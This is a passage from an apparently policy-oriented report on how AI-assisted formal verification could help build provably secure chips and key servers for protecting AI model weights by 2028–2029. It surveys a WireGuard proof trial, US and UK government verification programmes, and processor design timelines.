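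AI can reduce that part too, since reading a draft is usually faster than writing one. But the reader has to notice the difference between > and ≥, and may become less careful after hundreds of correct drafts. AI should save the most work on invariants, which require rare skills and which a program can check, and on repairing proofs after a design change. It should save the least where a component needs a new definition of security, as the HSMs did.

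Galois' *High Voltage* describes a trial of AI-assisted proof that RAND conceived and funded. Galois and the company Math, Inc. set out to verify about 1,200 lines of Linux kernel code with the help of AI, faster than people could by hand. The code carries out the WireGuard handshake, in which two computers agree on keys for an encrypted connection.

The trial concerns software, but it is relevant to the key server that would release a model's decryption key, because that server has to perform a similar exchange. WireGuard has a published protocol to serve as a specification, so a success would be better evidence of how much work proofs take than of how much work it takes to decide what to prove.

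### Government programmes

In its report on the defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2026, the US Senate Armed Services Committee directed the Secretary of Defense to develop a strategy for moving the formal methods research of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, into production. *Provable Security* (Shull, 2026), a set of slides from the department responsible, quotes the committee's text. Most of the text concerns software, but the committee notes that formal methods have also secured hardware.

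Shull names four obstacles: a shortage of trained people, the difficulty of fitting special tools into normal development, a belief that verification costs too much, and a lack of policies that reward adoption. AI might ease the first two. The department is collecting evidence on the third from pilot projects that run from 2025 to 2028.

The draft strategy proposes five levels of assurance, so that a programme can begin cheaply. The first requires an automatically extracted description of a system's architecture, and the third a certificate that the code has no memory errors. The fourth requires proofs of stated properties, and the fifth adds full specifications of correct behaviour and proofs of security against defined threats. Shull says many programmes could benefit from the lighter practices. The chips RAND envisages at SL5 would need the fourth or fifth level, where the costs are highest.

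The United Kingdom has a programme that aims to reduce the cost of proof by using AI to expand the speed, scale and scope of formal verification. In a thesis for ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research, Ammann (2026) argues that AI agents now produce software much faster than people can verify it.

Other programmes apply formal reasoning to the behaviour of AI systems. DARPA's CLARA programme seeks to combine machine learning with automated reasoning (Daigle, *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*, 2026). In August, experts met at a workshop to discuss formal methods for AI in national security and critical infrastructure. The workshop's questions include whom the participants trust to build rigorous security guarantees, and how that has changed since 2022 (Idaho National Laboratory, *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop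 Breakout Questions*, 2026). Neither is about protecting weights, but both could train people and produce tools that hardware designers need.

### The timetable to 2028 or 2029

The SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029 leaves little time to design new chips. Organisations can start much sooner on lower security levels. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls that an organisation can introduce within six to 12 months. New chips take longer than that, even if the proofs require no work.

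Kaivola and colleagues say a new Intel processor takes two to three years to reach tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory for its first samples. It usually takes another nine to 12 months to make the design good enough for production. On that schedule, a project that began in October 2026 would reach tape-out between October 2028 and October 2029, and production quality between July 2029 and October 2030. The buyer would still have to install the chips and evaluate the system around them.

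These 2009 figures are for a large processor. A small security chip should take less time, and AI may also shorten the design work. But AI does little to speed up fabrication or the physical inspection of samples, and a certification body may take months to complete its review.

Proof work can proceed alongside the design, as Intel's did, but only if it starts early. A project of 20 person-years takes eight people two and a half years. Intel completed most of one group of its proofs after the first tape-out, when engineers could still correct the design before mass production. A company making a security chip could also finish proofs in this period if it budgets for a second set of masks.

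The realistic candidates for 2028 are therefore parts that already exist or need no new factory run. Data diodes are on sale, although the Fox DataDiode's certificate expires in September 2028. An organisation could load a verified output limiter into an FPGA, as long as it is willing to rely on the manufacturer's protection of the loading process. A new key-guarding chip based on the Ibex processor might be ready by 2029 if work started soon, since its designers could reuse the processor's proof. Accelerators for 2028 are probably too far along for a new proof to change their design, so buyers will depend on whatever verification the manufacturers have already done.
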